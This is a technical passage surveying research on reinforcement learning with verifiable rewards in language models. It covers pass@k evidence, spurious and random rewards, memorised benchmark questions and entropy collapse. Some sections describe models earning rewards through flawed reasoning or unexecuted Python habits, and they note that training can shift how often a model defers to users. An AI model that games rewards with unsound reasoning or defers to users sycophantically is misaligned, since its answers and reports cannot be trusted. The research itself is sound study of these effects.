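*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the objection with a metric called CoT-pass@k. It uses the same estimator but counts a response only if both its answer and its chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before its answer, are correct. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of a newer DeepSeek-R1 judged each response's reasoning three times. The researchers plotted the results under three rules, which required at least one, most or all of the verdicts to be favourable.

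They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-32B, one of the pairs Yue and colleagues tested. With ordinary pass@k, the base model again caught up with the trained one and sometimes passed it. With CoT-pass@k, the trained model stayed ahead at every k up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The gap was wider on AIME 2025, which postdates the base model's training data. The base model often reached right answers through faulty reasoning. In one problem about a rhombus drawn on a hyperbola, it assumed the rhombus was a square and still got the correct answer, 480.

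The advantage was small on MATH500 and AMC 2023, where the base model reasons correctly within a few attempts, and absent on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that Minerva's physics questions and free-form answers are too unlike the integer-answer problems in DAPO's training. The judge may also be biased. It is instructed to count missing steps as an error, so it may reject short but sound derivations. Conversely, if it sometimes approves bad reasoning, that would help the base model at large k, since a single false approval counts as a success.

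The reward tilt predicts most of the result that Wen and colleagues take as evidence against mere reweighting. The checker does not score whether reasoning is valid, but valid reasoning correlates with correct answers, so reweighting should make it more common. Their own theorem shows the same effect for GRPO. Suppose valid reasoning leads to the right answer 90 percent of the time, flawed reasoning does so 20 percent of the time, and 30 percent of rollouts contain valid reasoning. The mean reward is then 0.41 and its standard deviation 0.49, so in a large group the average advantage is +1.00 for valid reasoning and −0.43 for flawed reasoning. A trained model can therefore reason better without learning any reasoning that its starting checkpoint lacked.

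The same researchers retrained a model with the DAPO recipe. After 180 steps, it answered most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of the correct responses still contained flawed reasoning.

### How much the result depends on the settings

Yue and colleagues found that the base models did worse at temperatures above 1.0, while the trained models' results hardly changed. They chose 0.6 because both did well there. They also raised the trained models' temperature until their output was as varied as the base models', which improved their pass@k slightly but did not close the gap with the base models. The prompts had no worked examples, and without them the base models often gave badly formatted or nonsensical responses. This probably handicapped the base models, so it is more notable that they caught up with the trained models.

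The token limit matters more, because a response that reaches it before giving an answer counts as wrong, and starting checkpoints tend to write longer responses. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) tested DeepScaleR-1.5B and its starting checkpoint on the same 1,000 problems at three token limits.

| Token limit | Responses cut off, starting checkpoint / trained | Trained model's lead at k = 1 | Lead at the largest k | Do the curves cross? |
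|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% / 12.2% | +19.1 points | +0.5 (k = 64) | No |
| 16,000 | 15.5% / 1.9% | +8.3 points | −1.1 (k = 256) | Apparently, but within the noise |
| 32,000 | 5.6% / 0.4% | +7.6 points | −1.5 (k = 64) | Yes |

More than half of the apparent gain at the shortest token limit came from the starting checkpoint running out of tokens. A token limit can also bias the comparison against the trained model. On code with a limit of 2,000 tokens, two trained models scored below their starting checkpoint at every k up to 64, although both beat it at k = 1 with a limit of 8,000.

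Yang also questions whether the published crossings are statistically sound. Neighbouring points on a pass@k curve reuse the same responses, so separate error bars at each k cannot show that the curves cross. Yang instead computes the difference in pass@k between the two models on the same problems and builds a band that should contain the whole difference curve 95 percent of the time. A crossing counts only if the band lies entirely above zero at some k and entirely below zero at a larger k.

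Tests of nine public models at limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens produced one narrow pass, which did not hold after correction for the number of tests. The nine included the four SimpleRL-Zoo models from the study by Yue and colleagues. All four of their curves visibly crossed between k = 25 and k = 74, but three of the crossings were within the noise.

This does not refute the original result. Yang's 1,000 problems were not the Minerva set on which the 9-point gap appeared, and the token limit for these models was half as large. The test also often misses small losses. One model seemed to fall 0.9 points behind, but in simulations the test had only a 21 percent chance of detecting a loss of that size.

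A later, cleaner test used 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training data and a limit of 32,768 tokens. Two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters led their starting models at k = 1 but trailed them at k = 128. DeepScaleR went from 7.6 points ahead to 2.0 behind, and a model from the longer ProRL training went from 11.4 ahead to 2.1 behind. Neither of two models with 7 billion parameters showed a confirmed loss, and one of them, AceReason-Nemotron-7B, was still 0.8 points ahead at k = 128.

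### Which problems a trained model loses

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, found the loss in GRPO runs with three different random seeds, concentrated on problems that the base model rarely solves. The proposed explanation is that these rare successes vanish before training can reinforce them. At a success rate of 2 percent, 85 percent of groups of eight rollouts contain no correct one, so the update has nothing to reinforce, while updates for other problems keep changing the shared parameters. Zhou tested a remedy that trains normally on problems where the base model has shown enough successes and keeps the model close to its original behaviour on riskier ones. It beat plain GRPO both on single attempts and at large k, which suggests that the loss comes from the training recipe and that developers can reduce it.

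Yang's data show that rarity is only part of the explanation. In the ProRL comparison, the starting checkpoint solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. The trained model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. The reward tilt alone cannot produce this difference, because it gives problems with the same starting success rate the same final rate. Yang's derivation shows that when training combines the reward tilt with power sharpening, the outcome depends on how concentrated the wrong answers are.

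Suppose the starting model gives the single correct response a probability of 10 percent on each of two problems. On the first, the wrong responses are 90 alternatives at 1 percent each. On the second, one wrong response has 60 percent and 30 others have 1 percent each. Raising these probabilities to an exponent of 3, multiplying the correct response's by a reward factor of E = e², and renormalizing increases the success rate to 99 percent on the first problem and cuts it to 3 percent on the second.

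The problems that the trained models could no longer solve fit this pattern. DeepScaleR never solved 33 of the 1,060 competition problems that its starting checkpoint had solved at least once, and without those 33 the crossing disappears. More than half of its responses to them gave the same wrong answer, often the starting checkpoint's most common one. Chance explains some of these cases, since a model that solves a problem once in 128 attempts on average will fail all 128 about 37 percent of the time. But Yang took 4,352 samples for each of 22 such problems from another test of the ProRL model, and the model still never solved 13 of them.

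For nine problems that the trained model kept failing, Yang gave it the beginning of a correct derivation written by the starting checkpoint. The model never reached the right answer from the first 128 tokens, and it did so only 17 percent of the time from the first 4,096, which were nearly the whole solution. But it improved on other hard problems. Among those that the starting checkpoint had solved once in 128 attempts and DeepScaleR still solved, the median success rate was seven times as high as before.

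### What crossing curves prove

A genuine crossing of the pass@k curves shows that training made at least one solvable problem harder, which the literal tilt formula does not allow. The model may still have learned something new, since a model that gained ten problems previously beyond its reach and lost twelve others would end up behind. AceReason's curve stays ahead at every k, but this does not prove new ability either, because the formula predicts the same result. Pass@k curves therefore cannot distinguish the two accounts, although both sides have used them to do so.

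Direct evidence of new ability would be a problem that the starting checkpoint fails many times and the trained model solves. "Many" needs a number, because a large enough k finds anything. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and rest their case on the budgets of 128 to 1,024 attempts at which the base model already succeeds. Wu and colleagues went to as many as 8,192 attempts on mathematics and 16,384 on some puzzles, and counted the problems that only one of the two models solved. Their figures for four trained models are:

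| Trained model | Solved by both | Only by the trained model | Only by the starting checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 |

After training, the larger models solve few problems that their starting models could not, and they lose the ability to solve more problems than they gain. Some of these gains and losses are due to chance. If the starting and trained models each solve a problem once in 8,192 attempts on average, the problem will look newly gained 23 percent of the time and newly lost 23 percent of the time. Because chance would produce gains and losses equally often, the imbalance is probably real. OLMo-2, the smallest model, gained the most relative to what it could already do, which suggests that a weak starting checkpoint leaves more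 room for new solutions.

Some of the evidence at these budgets is weaker. Wu and colleagues report that, with 8,192 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the starting checkpoint solved 28 of the 30 problems (93.3 percent) and a ProRL model solved 25 (83.3 percent). But random guessing would solve nearly every AIME problem in that many attempts, so the gap may reflect how varied the two models' answers are more than how well they reason.

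Yue and colleagues are right that most of the single-attempt gain from ordinary runs comes from problems the starting checkpoint could already solve occasionally. Their claim that the starting checkpoint generally ends up ahead is too strong. Yang's stricter test confirms a loss for the trained model in only some cases, and there it is around 2 points. The claim that trained models are "bounded by" the base model is still a generalisation from runs in which gains were few.

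Pass@k is also a poor guide to conversational habits. A model that defers to the user in 95 percent of its responses has a more than 99 percent chance of giving at least one independent answer in 100 attempts. But a user normally sees only one response, so the frequency of deference matters, and reweighting changes that frequency.

### Learning from someone else's solutions

Distillation trains a model on a stronger model's responses, which can contain methods the student would not have sampled itself. Yue and colleagues compared Oat-Zero, which was trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on verifiable rewards, with a model distilled from the same base on long DeepSeek-R1 solutions. The distilled model stayed well above the base model at every k. They conclude that distillation expands what a model can solve and that reinforcement learning does not. However, the two models also differed in many other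 ways, including their training problems.

Yang ran a more controlled version with a single starting checkpoint, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and one pool of 8,000 problems. Four runs used GRPO for 100 updates. A fifth used SFT for 132 updates on the 1,405 problems in the pool that came with written solutions. On 3,000 new problems, one of the GRPO runs gained 23 points with one attempt per problem, about twice as much as SFT. All four GRPO runs fell behind the starting checkpoint at around 200 attempts per problem and were 10 to 17 problems behind at 4,096, although only one crossing met the strict criterion. SFT never fell behind and was 24 problems ahead at 4,096. The gaps at 4,096 attempts are under 1 percent of the test and come from short runs on a small model, but they agree with the distillation result.

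Teacher guidance and verifiable-reward training can also work together. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses large-k sampling to find problems near the edge of what the model can solve, then gives the model a teacher's guidance on a few of them. Once some attempts succeed, verifiable-reward training can make the model use the new approach often. The combination raised pass@256 more consistently than verifiable-reward training alone.

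## Why can random or wrong rewards improve a model?

Pass@k comparisons test the reweighting claim by measuring what a model can solve before and after training. Another test is to remove information about correctness from the reward and see how much of the improvement remains. If a model still improves when a coin toss decides its rewards, the improvement must come from something other than the checker.

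### Five rewards for one model

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO several times on the same problems and changed only the rule that assigns rewards of 0 or 1. Before training, the model solved 49.4 percent of MATH500.

| Reward | A response gets 1 if | Gain on MATH500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| True | its final answer is correct | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | its answer matches the most common one among 64 responses from the untrained model | +27.1 |
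| Incorrect label | its answer matches a majority answer that is wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss says so | +21.4 |
| Format | it contains a non-empty box for the final answer | +13.8 |

Random rewards produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from true ones. On AIME 2024, random and incorrect-label rewards each raised the score by about 10 points and true rewards by about 15, but 10 points on that test is only three problems. On AIME 2025, whose questions postdate the model's training data, true rewards had a clear advantage, and the others changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

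The reward tilt can account for most rows of the table, because most of these rewards still depend on what the response contains. Shao and colleagues suggest two reasons why the incorrect-label reward can improve a model. A response gets no reward unless it states an answer that the software can extract, and many wrong labels are close to the true value, so mostly sound working can lead to a reward. In both cases the reward is correlated with a good habit, so the tilt makes that habit more common.

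Rewarding responses by a fair coin toss, by contrast, gives every response the same expected reward, so the formula predicts no change on average. The model still gained 21 points. Giving a reward with probability 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001 also eventually raised MATH500 accuracy by 15 to 20 points. A probability of zero changed nothing, as expected.

### Python that nobody runs

Shao and colleagues looked for a habit that might explain the gain and found one they call code reasoning. Asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes a short Python program, then writes down what the program would print (10.816653826391969), and finally gives the correct answer, 3√13. No software runs the program; the model generates the output itself. Before training, 65.0 percent of its MATH500 responses contained Python. Those responses were correct 60.9 percent of the time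 and the rest 28.0 percent. (A table in the same paper gives 35.0 for the rest, but only 28.0 fits the overall score.)

Under random rewards, the share of responses with Python rose from 65 to 95.6 percent. The literal formula predicts no change, so the rise looks more like power sharpening. If there were only two possible responses, one with Python and one without, raising their probabilities to about the fifth power and renormalizing would produce the same increase.

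After 150 steps of training with random rewards, the model's score had risen from 49.4 to 65.0 percent, or 78 more problems out of 500. The paper's breakdown shows that the model had switched from words to Python on 142 problems, and it now solved 98 of them instead of 34. On the 268 problems where it used Python both before and after training, it solved slightly fewer than before. But if each style had kept its original average accuracy, using Python on 82 percent of problems instead of 65 percent would have added less than 6 percentage points. Either the problems that switched were unusually well suited to code, or training improved something else as well. Shao and colleagues mention a decline in repetitive text as one possible improvement.

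To test whether code reasoning causes the improvement, researchers made the untrained model begin every response by saying it would use Python, which raised its score by 15.0 points. Rewarding only the word "python" brought code reasoning above 99 percent of responses within 20 steps and raised the score by at least as much. In the opposite test, they withheld the reward from any response that contained Python. The format reward then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The incorrect-label reward still gave its full gain on MATH500 and a smaller one on harder contests, so it must also bring out other habits.

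With true rewards, by contrast, Python use rose sharply at first, then fell as the model became more accurate at reasoning in words. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was learning something real from correct rewards, which did not happen with random rewards.

### Models that do not improve

Spurious rewards did little for models outside the Qwen family. OLMo-2-7B, which started at 9.0 percent on MATH500, gained 15.5 points from true rewards and essentially nothing from spurious ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained at most 7.4 points under any reward and got worse under some spurious ones.

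These models lacked a useful coding habit to amplify. Llama and the base OLMo-2 model never wrote Python on these problems. An OLMo-2 model trained with SFT wrote Python in 98.0 percent of its responses, but only 21.0 percent of those were correct, compared with 40.0 percent of its responses in words. The format and incorrect-label rewards lowered this model's score, but when Shao and colleagues combined them with the rule against Python, its score rose by 8.9 and 5.5 points. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B also did better in words than in code, and nearly all its improvement came from problems on which it stopped using Python. A similar reward can therefore raise or lower a model's score, depending on which habits the starting checkpoint has and which of them lead to correct answers.

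Evidence within the Qwen family also conflicts. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B learned well with the rewards reversed on 40 percent of the training questions, reaching 72.0 percent on MATH500 compared with 75.9 percent under clean rewards. At 50 percent, where the reward is uncorrelated with correctness overall, it learned nothing. That study used a different algorithm, PPO, and reversed rewards by question instead of tossing a coin for each response. Still, its result matches the simple theory's prediction and suggests that gains from pure noise depend on the setup.

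### Can clipping explain it?

Shao and colleagues propose that clipping, the cap in GRPO's training step, turns random rewards into a push towards whatever the model already does.

Suppose the caps are 1.2 and 0.8 times the old probability, and the model gives one token a probability of 90 percent. Rewards can raise it to at most 100 percent, which is 1.11 times the old value, so the upper cap never applies. Penalties can lower it until the lower cap stops them at 72 percent. A token with a probability of 2 percent reaches a cap after a small change in either direction, at 2.4 or 1.6 percent. Over many random rewards, the common token is capped only when its probability falls, so it tends to gain probability at the expense of rarer ones.

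The caps can take effect only if the software makes several updates from the same batch of rollouts, since no probability has changed before the first update. Shao and colleagues removed the effect of clipping in three ways: by turning it off in the code, and by changing either of two batch sizes so that each batch of rollouts was used for only one update. With clipping, random rewards raised both accuracy and Python use, but no run without clipping did so within 650 steps. When they repeated the runs without clipping from other random seeds, however, accuracy varied widely, and some runs improved a great deal by chance. Clipping may therefore make the improvement more reliable, but it cannot be necessary.

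The first version of Shao and colleagues' paper did not settle on a mechanism, but the February 2026 revision presents clipping bias as the explanation. Two other groups disagree. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, derive a limit on how large the bias can be and conclude that it gives the model no useful signal under random rewards. In their analysis, clipping lowers entropy, which makes the model more confident, but this improves accuracy only if the answers it favours are good.

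The other objection comes from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which gave random rewards to OLMo-2 checkpoints and counted how often clipping could have mattered. In the main experiments, about 0.24 percent of 434,000 training steps contained any token outside the caps. In an earlier set of 27,500 steps, none did, yet some of those runs improved. This is strong evidence against clipping as a general explanation, but it does not show what happened in the Qwen runs, which used different settings.

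#### How noise can change a model without clipping

Mao and colleagues prove that, without clipping and other extra terms, the average update under rewards assigned by coin toss is exactly zero for every prompt. This is because swapping the ones and zeros in any group of rollouts reverses every advantage, and both assignments are equally likely. The model's average behaviour can still change, because its output probabilities do not change in proportion to its parameters.

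If a model uses a method 10 percent of the time and a single score controls the choice, a random update that raises the score by 1 increases the method's share to 23.2 percent, and one that lowers it by 1 reduces the share to 3.9 percent. When both updates are equally likely, the average share is 13.6 percent, so the method becomes more common on average even though the average update is zero. Starting from 90 percent, the same updates would reduce the average share to 86.4 percent. Such noise pulls average shares towards one half, so it cannot by itself explain why Python use rose from 65 to 95.6 percent. An individual run can still drift to an extreme and stay there, because a method the model has stopped using appears in no rollouts and receives no updates.

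The size of these random movements depends on the model and the prompts, because both determine which responses appear. The mathematics does not fix whether accuracy rises or falls.

### Memorised test questions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, propose another explanation for the gains, that Qwen may have seen the test questions during pretraining. They gave models the first 60 percent of each MATH500 problem and asked them to continue the text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6 percent of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B for 3.8 percent. Qwen also answered 53.6 percent of these incomplete problems correctly, compared with 2.4 percent for Llama. On LiveMathBench problems released in May 2025, after the Qwen model, neither model completed any problem exactly, and Qwen answered only 2.0 percent correctly.

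On this account, training on spurious rewards helps the model retrieve answers it has already stored. Wu and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on arithmetic expressions generated from random numbers and operations, which could not have leaked into its training data. Correct rewards improved the model steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly damaged the model.

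*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Mao and colleagues, 2026) looked for the retrieval inside the network. Using incomplete prompts and interventions on the network's internal activity, it argued that middle layers retrieve the stored answer and later layers adapt to it. But the researchers counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This partly assumes the conclusion, because a model could also start to solve a question it had never seen.

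The evidence of leakage is convincing and makes MATH500 a poor test for Qwen models, but it is less clear that leakage explains the whole gain. Wu and colleagues argue that if strong mathematical ability were the cause, random rewards would also have worked on clean problems. But their clean problems were long calculations with random numbers, which are a narrow test of that ability and may offer the model no better method to switch to. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it could not have done by recalling stored answers. When they retold the problems with a different story, the model stopped using code. This suggests that it had memorised a type of solution tied to familiar wording.

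Part of the measured gain may come from a poor starting prompt. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template, the standard text placed around a user's question, sharply lowered the base model's score. Much of the apparent improvement from training only brought the model back to its score without the template. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues describe a prompt unrelated to the task that raised the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points over its default prompt, almost as much as training on random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claimed improvement in reasoning should at least exceed what ordinary prompting achieves without training. By that standard, most of the random-reward gain is performance the base model could already reach with a better prompt.

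### Does a stronger starting model need less information?

Chen and colleagues reject contamination as the full explanation because they also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. Shao and colleagues had found little or no gain for Llama. The two findings may be compatible, because Chen and colleagues included distilled models, which may have more unused ability that training can bring out.

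They attribute the gains to the starting model's accuracy. Random rewards reinforce far fewer mistakes in a model that solves seven problems in eight than in one that solves only one in eight, because the first model makes fewer mistakes. But random rewards also penalise more correct responses when the model is accurate. Shao and colleagues had raised this objection to a simpler version of the idea, noting that GRPO's advantages sum to zero, so if most of the rewarded responses are correct, most of the penalised ones are too.

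Mao and colleagues tested the role of the starting model separately, using two OLMo-2-7B checkpoints. One came from the end of pretraining, and the other from shortly after the start of mid-training, when the developers trained the model on a smaller, curated mixture of data. Each checkpoint generated a set of rollouts, and the researchers trained both checkpoints on each set with the same random rewards. Accuracy on new arithmetic word problems started at 2.5 percent for the earlier checkpoint and 13.5 percent for the later one. Each combination of checkpoint and rollout set had 16 runs of 500 updates.

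| Rollouts from | Model trained | Best final score | Mean gain, 16 runs | Mean gain, excluding the best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 9.5% | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| End of pretraining | Mid-training | 80.0% | +4.5 | +0.4 |
| Mid-training | End of pretraining | 14.0% | +2.9 | +2.3 |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 57.0% | +13.7 | +11.7 |

The models trained on identical rollouts, so rollout quality cannot explain the difference between them. Something about the later checkpoint made it respond more. The evidence for this is much stronger with the mid-training rollouts, where the later checkpoint's advantage is spread over many runs. With rollouts from the end of pretraining, nearly all of its average gain comes from one run that reached 80 percent, and the other 15 barely moved.

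#### Best runs are not typical runs

The 80 percent figure is easy to misread. If one run in 16 does very well, training 16 models gives a 64 percent chance of at least one such run, while training one model gives a 6 percent chance. The best result also tends to improve with the number of runs, so some of the paper's comparisons of random and true rewards are unfair because they set the best of eight runs against the best of four.

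Choosing the best run also brings back information about the correct answers that the coin toss removed, because researchers need those answers to know which run is best. Mao and colleagues show that selecting one of 16 runs conveys at most four bits about the answers, but the choice can change the reported score by dozens of points. The best run shows that random updates can reach a high score from a given checkpoint, but the mean is the better measure of what random-reward training usually does.

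### A mathematics instruction without a question

Mao and colleagues also tested whether the prompts provide information that random rewards lack. They took an OLMo-2 checkpoint from the end of mid-training, which solved 20.5 percent of the test problems, and replaced the training questions with random tokens. In one condition, the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. In the other, the whole prompt was random. Both conditions used random rewards and 32 runs, and every test used real questions with the instruction.

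The best run with the instruction reached 68.5 percent, while every recorded score without it stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent. The parameters changed by similar amounts in both conditions, so too little training doesn't explain the lack of improvement without the instruction. Although 68.5 percent is a maximum, the comparison is fair because both conditions had the same number of runs. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

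An instruction to do mathematics apparently makes the model produce mathematical behaviour even when there is no problem to solve, and random updates sometimes make that behaviour more reliable. The improvement may be shallow, since the test allowed only 96 tokens per response and a model could gain by learning to reach an answer sooner or state it clearly. Mao and colleagues accept that the model may simply have become better at producing answers it could already work out.

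They also describe experiments by Clay and colleagues (2026) in which random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math when the prompts were mathematical. With prompts from ordinary conversations, the model improved little on MATH and got worse on AMC, another set of contest problems. The prompts therefore influence which habits random updates affect.

### What training can reach from a given checkpoint

Mao and colleagues use these findings to define reachability, a measure of how much a model can improve from a given checkpoint. It is the highest average score that any training procedure in an allowed set attains within a fixed budget. If the allowed procedures are those that receive no feedback about correctness, they include random-reward training, so its average gain is a lower bound on what the checkpoint could gain without such feedback. Because reachability is defined by averages over runs, the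 best of several runs is not an estimate of it.

A model's current accuracy can be a poor guide to how much reinforcement learning can improve it. Two OLMo-2 checkpoints both solved 3.5 percent of the arithmetic problems, but under true rewards the best run from one reached 8.5 percent and the best from the other reached 55 percent. To see how this potential for improvement develops, the researchers trained 37 checkpoints from pretraining and mid-training with both true and random rewards, and they describe three regimes.

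- An early checkpoint, after 34 billion tokens of pretraining, was "dormant". It gained an average of 0.4 points from true rewards and 0.5 from random ones.
- The checkpoint from the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, was "receptive". True rewards added an average of 79.5 points to its starting score of 2.5 percent, but random rewards added only 4.3.
- The checkpoint 5 billion tokens into mid-training was "autodidactic", or self-taught. Random rewards added an average of 26.8 points to its starting score of 13.5 percent. Four of the eight runs accounted for most of this, ending between 59.0 and 77.5 percent.

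The last regime is unstable. Across the 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average change under random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three checkpoints. The smaller SmolLM2-1.7B never reached this regime, and OLMo-3-7B reached it later in mid-training than OLMo-2.

The timing may also have a simpler explanation. OLMo-2's mid-training data included school-level arithmetic word problems similar to those in the test, with worked solutions. The test problems were newly generated, so the model cannot have memorised their answers, but it had just been trained on the same type of problem. Perhaps random rewards work best soon after a model has learned a skill that it does not yet use consistently.

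The receptive regime matters most for the reweighting claim. In this regime, a model went from solving 2.5 percent of problems on a single attempt to averaging 82 percent after training on true rewards. Random rewards hardly helped it, so most of the gain came from the information in the reward. Reweighting could still describe the result, since a model that rarely solves a problem on one attempt may still solve it at least once in a hundred attempts. Mao and colleagues did not measure pass@k after training, but they name it as a next step.

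### How much of an ordinary gain owes nothing to the reward

Subtracting the random-reward gain from the true-reward gain gives a rough estimate of how much the checker's information contributes. That is about 8 of the 29 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, and essentially all of the 15.5 points for OLMo-2-7B. The estimate is rough because the two runs can improve the model in different ways, as the later decline in Python use under true rewards shows. Even so, a random-reward run is a useful control, and the lay summary of *Spurious Rewards* for the 2026 ICML conference recommends including one when testing any new method.

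Qwen's gain from random rewards is good evidence that training can bring out abilities the model already had, because random rewards could not have taught it any mathematics. The gain is also evidence that the tilt formula does not fully describe the training, since the formula attributes every change to differences in reward. Something else in the procedure, whether clipping, random drift or the influence of the prompts, can change a habit substantially. Training may therefore change how much a model defers, even if the checker never scores deference and deferring is unrelated to getting the answer right.

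## Which probabilities does the training move, and why does variety fall?

Verifiable-reward training changes a few next-token probabilities a lot and most of them very little. It also usually makes a model's responses more alike. The reward tilt explains some of this loss of variety, but the rest must have other causes, which can also change habits that the checker never scores.

### Token entropy and its collapse

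The usual measure of variety is token entropy. At each position in a response, the model gives every possible next token a probability p, and the entropy at that position is

H = −(sum over all tokens of p × log p)

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is 0 if the next token is certain, 0.33 if two tokens have probabilities of 90 and 10 percent, and 0.69 if they are equally likely. Researchers average the entropy over all positions in a set of responses. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found higher entropy at words that steer an argument, such as "first", "because" and "however".

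In most runs without a countermeasure, average entropy falls quickly and ends near zero, which researchers call entropy collapse. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems, and its entropy fell from about 0.37 to 0.018.

Collapse can also stop learning, because nearly identical rollouts tend to be all right or all wrong, which leaves GRPO nothing to reinforce. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes a model that began GRPO with very low entropy after 5.8 passes through its SFT data. Between steps 50 and 200, its success rate on a single attempt fell from 8.5 to 2.0 percent. At those rates, the share of eight-rollout groups with at least one correct rollout falls from about half to 15 percent.

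### Is entropy the price of better scores?

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, argue that training buys performance with entropy. They fitted the formula

R = −a × e^H + b

where R is the score on test problems, H is the average entropy, and a and b are fitted constants. Entropy cannot fall below zero, so the score cannot rise above b − a. According to a June 2025 blog post of the same title, the study covered eleven models from four families and three training algorithms, all without a KL penalty. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73 percent and the models had made 76 percent of their eventual gain. Constants fitted to the first 36 steps predicted scores over the next 200 with an error of about 1 percent.

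These figures fit the formula. If entropy starts at 0.3 and falls by 73 percent to 0.081, e^H falls from 1.350 to 1.084, which is 76 percent of the way to 1. But e^H is almost linear in H at such low entropies, so the formula means little more than that scores rise in proportion as entropy falls. Two quantities that both change quickly and then level off will often fit such a formula, whether or not one causes the other.

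Some experiments suggest that training can raise accuracy without a lasting loss of entropy. Jin and colleagues added an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below its starting value. Entropy dipped and then returned to about where it began, while accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and ended above that of the ordinary run. Cui and colleagues devised two other methods for keeping entropy up, and verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for an open-source training library, reports the results. Once entropy under ordinary GRPO had levelled off, entropy under one of these methods, KL-Cov, was more than ten times as high. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with KL-Cov averaged 52.2 percent over seven benchmarks, compared with 45.8 percent for GRPO. If a and b had stayed the same, higher entropy would have meant a lower score, so the constants must depend on the training method. The ceiling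 b − a therefore applies to a particular training method, and a different method can exceed it.

Entropy is also a poor predictor of scores. In the runs by Jin and colleagues, its rank correlation with average accuracy ranged from −0.89 on a coding benchmark to +0.63 on an instruction-following test. Chen and colleagues cite work that deliberately minimises entropy and still reports gains.

### Why rewarding common tokens lowers entropy

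For a small update of the tilting kind, the change in entropy is approximately

change in H ≈ −(step size) × covariance of log p and the advantage

Entropy falls if the tokens the model already favours tend to have higher advantages, and rises if they tend to have lower ones. *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that entropy stays the same, to a first approximation, when the covariance is zero. Cui and colleagues report that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, which would explain the steady decline in entropy.

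*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives a more detailed formula for GRPO, in which the effect of an update depends on how common the token was and whether its rollout succeeded.

| Token | In a correct rollout | In a wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Common | entropy falls | entropy rises |
| Rare | entropy rises | entropy falls |

A token counts as common here if its probability is above e^(−H). Hao and colleagues tested both formulas against the measured change in entropy at individual tokens. The rank correlation was between 0.61 and 0.72 for their formula and at most 0.08 for the covariance estimate. Cui and colleagues, however, say their covariance matched the entropy changes exactly. Hao and colleagues attribute the covariance estimate's poor result to an assumption that different prompts in a batch have the same entropy. The covariance rule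 gives the right direction for a single set of probabilities, but an average over a batch is a poor guide to any one token.

Jin and colleagues trace the collapse in variety to tokens with positive advantages. Raising the probability of a sampled token lowers that of every other token. Because the model samples common tokens most often, rewards mostly make common tokens more common. Rewarding a rare token raises entropy, but this rarely happens. Penalties also fall mostly on common tokens, so they tend to raise entropy by shifting probability to other tokens.

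To test this, they trained one model only on tokens with advantages of zero or more and another only on tokens with advantages of zero or less. The first ended with an entropy of 0.015, lower than under ordinary GRPO, and the second at 0.88, well above the starting value. Hao and colleagues saw the same contrast in their runs.

Collapse also affects calibration, meaning here how well the model's probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave higher probabilities to the tokens of correct responses than to those of incorrect ones. After GRPO, both sets of probabilities had risen and the gap between them had narrowed. When Jin and colleagues varied the entropy bonus, including a negative bonus that encouraged collapse, the runs with the lowest entropy were the most overconfident. Higher confidence may matter in conversation, because a user's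 claim is less likely to overturn an answer with a larger lead in probability, whether or not the answer is right.

### A few tokens carry most of the gain

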